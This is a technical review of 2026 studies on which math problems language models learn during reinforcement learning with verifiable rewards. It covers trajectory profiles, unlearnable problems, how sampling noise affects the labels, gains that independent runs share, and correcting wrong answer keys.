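Researchers call a problem learnable if its success rate rises over training. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with 16 attempts at each problem per epoch. They summarised each problem's reward trajectory by its gain (late average minus early average), its standard deviation σ, and the R² of a linear fit, then sorted the trajectories into six profiles.

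| Profile | Rule | Counts as learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | gain above 0.4, with R² above 0.4 or σ at most 0.35 | yes |
| Sluggish | gain between 0.15 and 0.4, or σ above 0.35 | yes |
| Ineffective | gain between −0.05 and 0.15, σ at most 0.35 | yes |
| Mastered | early reward above 0.9, gain below 0.1 | no |
| Unlearned | late reward below 0.1, gain below 0.1 | no |
| Forgetting | gain below −0.05 | no |

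The rules overlap, so a problem that the model solves at a steady 95% rate fits both "ineffective" and "mastered", and its label depends on which rule comes first. Zhou and colleagues treat the profiles as a diagnostic aid, not a definition.

To test whether problems keep the same profile across runs, they trained the same model separately on two sets of 512 problems that had 256 in common. On the shared problems, Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.776 for the six profiles and 0.879 for the split into learnable and not learnable. About 41% of the full pool counted as learnable. If the same was true of the shared problems, about 94% of them fell on the same side of that split in both runs.

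Some of that agreement comes from the starting success rate, because a problem the model already solves every time can only be classed as "mastered". Zhou and colleagues therefore compared groups of problems with the same average starting rate but high or low gains. Models trained on the high-gain half reached a higher peak accuracy in all six comparisons. For the hardest mathematics problems, peak accuracy was 43.4% with the high-gain half and 33.8% with the low-gain half, but accuracy averaged over the whole run differed by less than two percentage points.

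The learnable 41% also brought a new model to the same final accuracy as the full pool in 3.6 times fewer steps. Finding that subset had taken a full training run, so Zhou and colleagues built a faster estimate from a probe run on 512 problems. They multiply the room for improvement (1 minus the early success rate) by the gain and choose high-scoring problems more often. This raised the 1.7-billion-weight model's peak accuracy in mathematics from 39.7% to 41.1%. The study measures only rewards, so it does not connect the profiles to gradients or weight movement.

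### Unlearnable problems and gradient similarity

Some problems stay hard even though the model occasionally solves them during training. Chen, He and Zhao (*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, 2026) call a problem hard if the model solves it less than 10% of the time before training. They call a hard problem unlearnable if it earned at least one reward during training but the final model still solves it less than 10% of the time, measured over 32 attempts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three runs, 26% were learnable in all three, and 24% earned no reward in at least one run. The other 20% changed groups between runs.

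Chen and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems, but none succeeded. They replayed old successes so that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one, increased the group to 64 attempts, trained directly on correct solutions, and relaxed GRPO's limits on each update.

For 100 problems from each group, they then sampled 1,000 attempts from the initial model, averaged the gradients of the correct ones, and measured the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of problems. Easy problems had similar gradients, while the gradients of unlearnable problems resembled neither one another nor those of other problems. A training step on one problem helps another only if their gradients align, so training on other problems would help little with the unlearnable ones.

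The attempts that reached correct answers were also poor. In one example, the model got the right volume for a solid by treating it as a square with corners at negative coordinates. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces a method that fails on other problems, much as a wrong label would. With longer training, some unlearnable problems suddenly earned high rewards while performance on other problems fell, which looks like memorisation.

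Writing new training problems did not help much. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write variants that could be solved by the same strategy, but the variants' gradients often differed greatly from those of the originals. Hard problems had more typical gradients in two models that had undergone mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on about 20 billion tokens. That comparison covered only gradients, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would succeed on those problems. The study measured rewards and gradients but not weight movement.

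### How many attempts a label needs

A success rate measured from a few attempts is noisy. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, the measured rate is at least 12.5%, and the problem no longer counts as hard. Two evaluations of the same unchanged model, with eight attempts each, would therefore classify this problem differently 45% of the time.

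The next table gives the probability that a problem's measured success rate falls below 10%, from the binomial distribution.

| True success rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 93% | 99% |
| 15% | 27% | 27% | 4% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, applied this reasoning to the unlearnable problems of Chen and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 problems and defined the agreement between two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. They estimated an agreement of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 attempts, and reaching 0.90 takes a projected 242. At 32 attempts, two evaluations of the same trained model had an agreement of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for two separately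 trained models, so most of the apparent difference between runs was sampling error.

The rule for combining runs mattered even more. Chakma and colleagues counted 74 of the same 292 hard problems as unlearnable when they followed the original rule, which excludes any problem that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs. They counted 228 when they excluded only problems that earned no reward in any run. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and attempts it 56 times per run, the chance of no reward in a given run is 57%. The problem then has only a 1.5% chance of earning a reward in all five runs, but a 94% chance of earning one in at least one. Adding runs under the original rule therefore removes more of the hardest problems instead of averaging out the error.

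The label "unlearnable" is also too strong, and "slow to learn" would be more accurate. The success rate on these problems rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, roughly a third of the rate for the learnable problems (0.112). The rate for the easy problems was 0.380.

Sampling also affects the gradient comparison. Suppose each correct attempt's gradient is a typical gradient for that problem, of length 1, plus random noise with an average squared length of 20. If the typical gradients of two problems have a cosine of 0.5, averaging K attempts per problem gives a measured cosine of about

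0.5 / (1 + 20/K)

The measured similarity is 0.14 with 8 correct attempts and 0.38 with 65, although the true similarity is the same. In the data of Chakma and colleagues, unlearnable problems had a median of 8 correct attempts and easy ones 65. Measured similarity was 2.3 times as high for easy problems as for unlearnable ones, but the ratio fell to 1.5 with 11 correct attempts for every problem.

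The remaining gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems, the easier ones, had enough correct attempts for the matched comparison. Chakma and colleagues also used one small model and a shorter limit on answer length than the original study. They measured rewards and gradients, but not weight movement.

### Gains that independent runs share

Learnability can be systematic even when labels for single problems are unreliable. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, evaluated 18 reinforcement-learning and related training runs, most of them by different research groups, that started from two base models. Each trained model made 64 attempts at each of up to 1,532 competition problems. Duan kept the problems that the base model rarely solved and measured how much each run raised the success rate.

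These problems were held out from training, so the study measures which problems a model gets better at, whatever it trained on. It calculates the gains from success rates, though Duan also tried to predict them from other measurements, such as the probabilities the base model gives to correct solutions. The study does not measure gradients or weight movement.

Duan split the runs into halves and correlated the halves' average gains to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any prediction could be expected to reach with the runs' average gains. The ceiling was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other. Some of the agreement between halves arises because every run's gain subtracts the same estimate of the base model's success rate. With separate estimates, the ceilings were still 0.80 and 0.84.

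The shared part accounted for 28% and 36% of the variation in a single run's gains, so one run's gains still poorly predict the next run's. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25, so whether a problem is learnable depends strongly on the model.

Measurements taken before training captured little of the shared part of the gains. The base model's success rate correlated with the gains at 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other. The best predictors, including a larger model's success rate, explained 30% and 24% of the explainable variation. The gains from one existing run by another group predicted a new run's gains better than any of these measurements, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34.

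### Wrong answer keys

If a model never earns a reward on a problem, the problem may be too hard or its answer key may be wrong. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, divide wrong keys into inactive and active ones. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the key lists 21. If the model never answers 21, every attempt earns zero and the problem produces no update, so the key is inactive and only wastes computation. If the model answers 21 once in eight attempts, GRPO reinforces that wrong answer with an advantage of 2.65, so the key is active.

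An inactive wrong key produces the same reward pattern as Zhou and colleagues' "unlearned" profile. An active one could resemble one of Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems, because the model occasionally earns a reward for a wrong answer while progress on other problems pulls it towards the right one. The model's answers are more informative than its rewards. If it answers 12 in 3, 4, 5 and then 6 of its eight attempts per epoch over four epochs, its reward on an inactive wrong key stays at zero, but its most common answer is becoming more common.

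Yang and colleagues use this to correct keys during training. They replace a key with the model's most common answer if that answer's share is rising and it was also the most common in earlier epochs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, half of them with inactive wrong keys. The model averaged 36.1% on six mathematics tests with the wrong keys uncorrected and 44.9% with corrections, about the same as the 44.5% it reached when only a tenth of the keys were wrong.

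The correction relies on early learning, as do many detectors of wrong image labels. Early in training, the model improved about equally on problems with right and wrong answer keys, and the problems with wrong keys fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues track answers and success rates, not weight movement. They prove that right answers emerge early under several assumptions, including that the gradients favouring right answers to the two kinds of problem point in similar directions on average. Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems fit that assumption poorly because their gradients resemble few others. The model's most common answer is therefore probably least reliable on the problems where rewards are also least informative.
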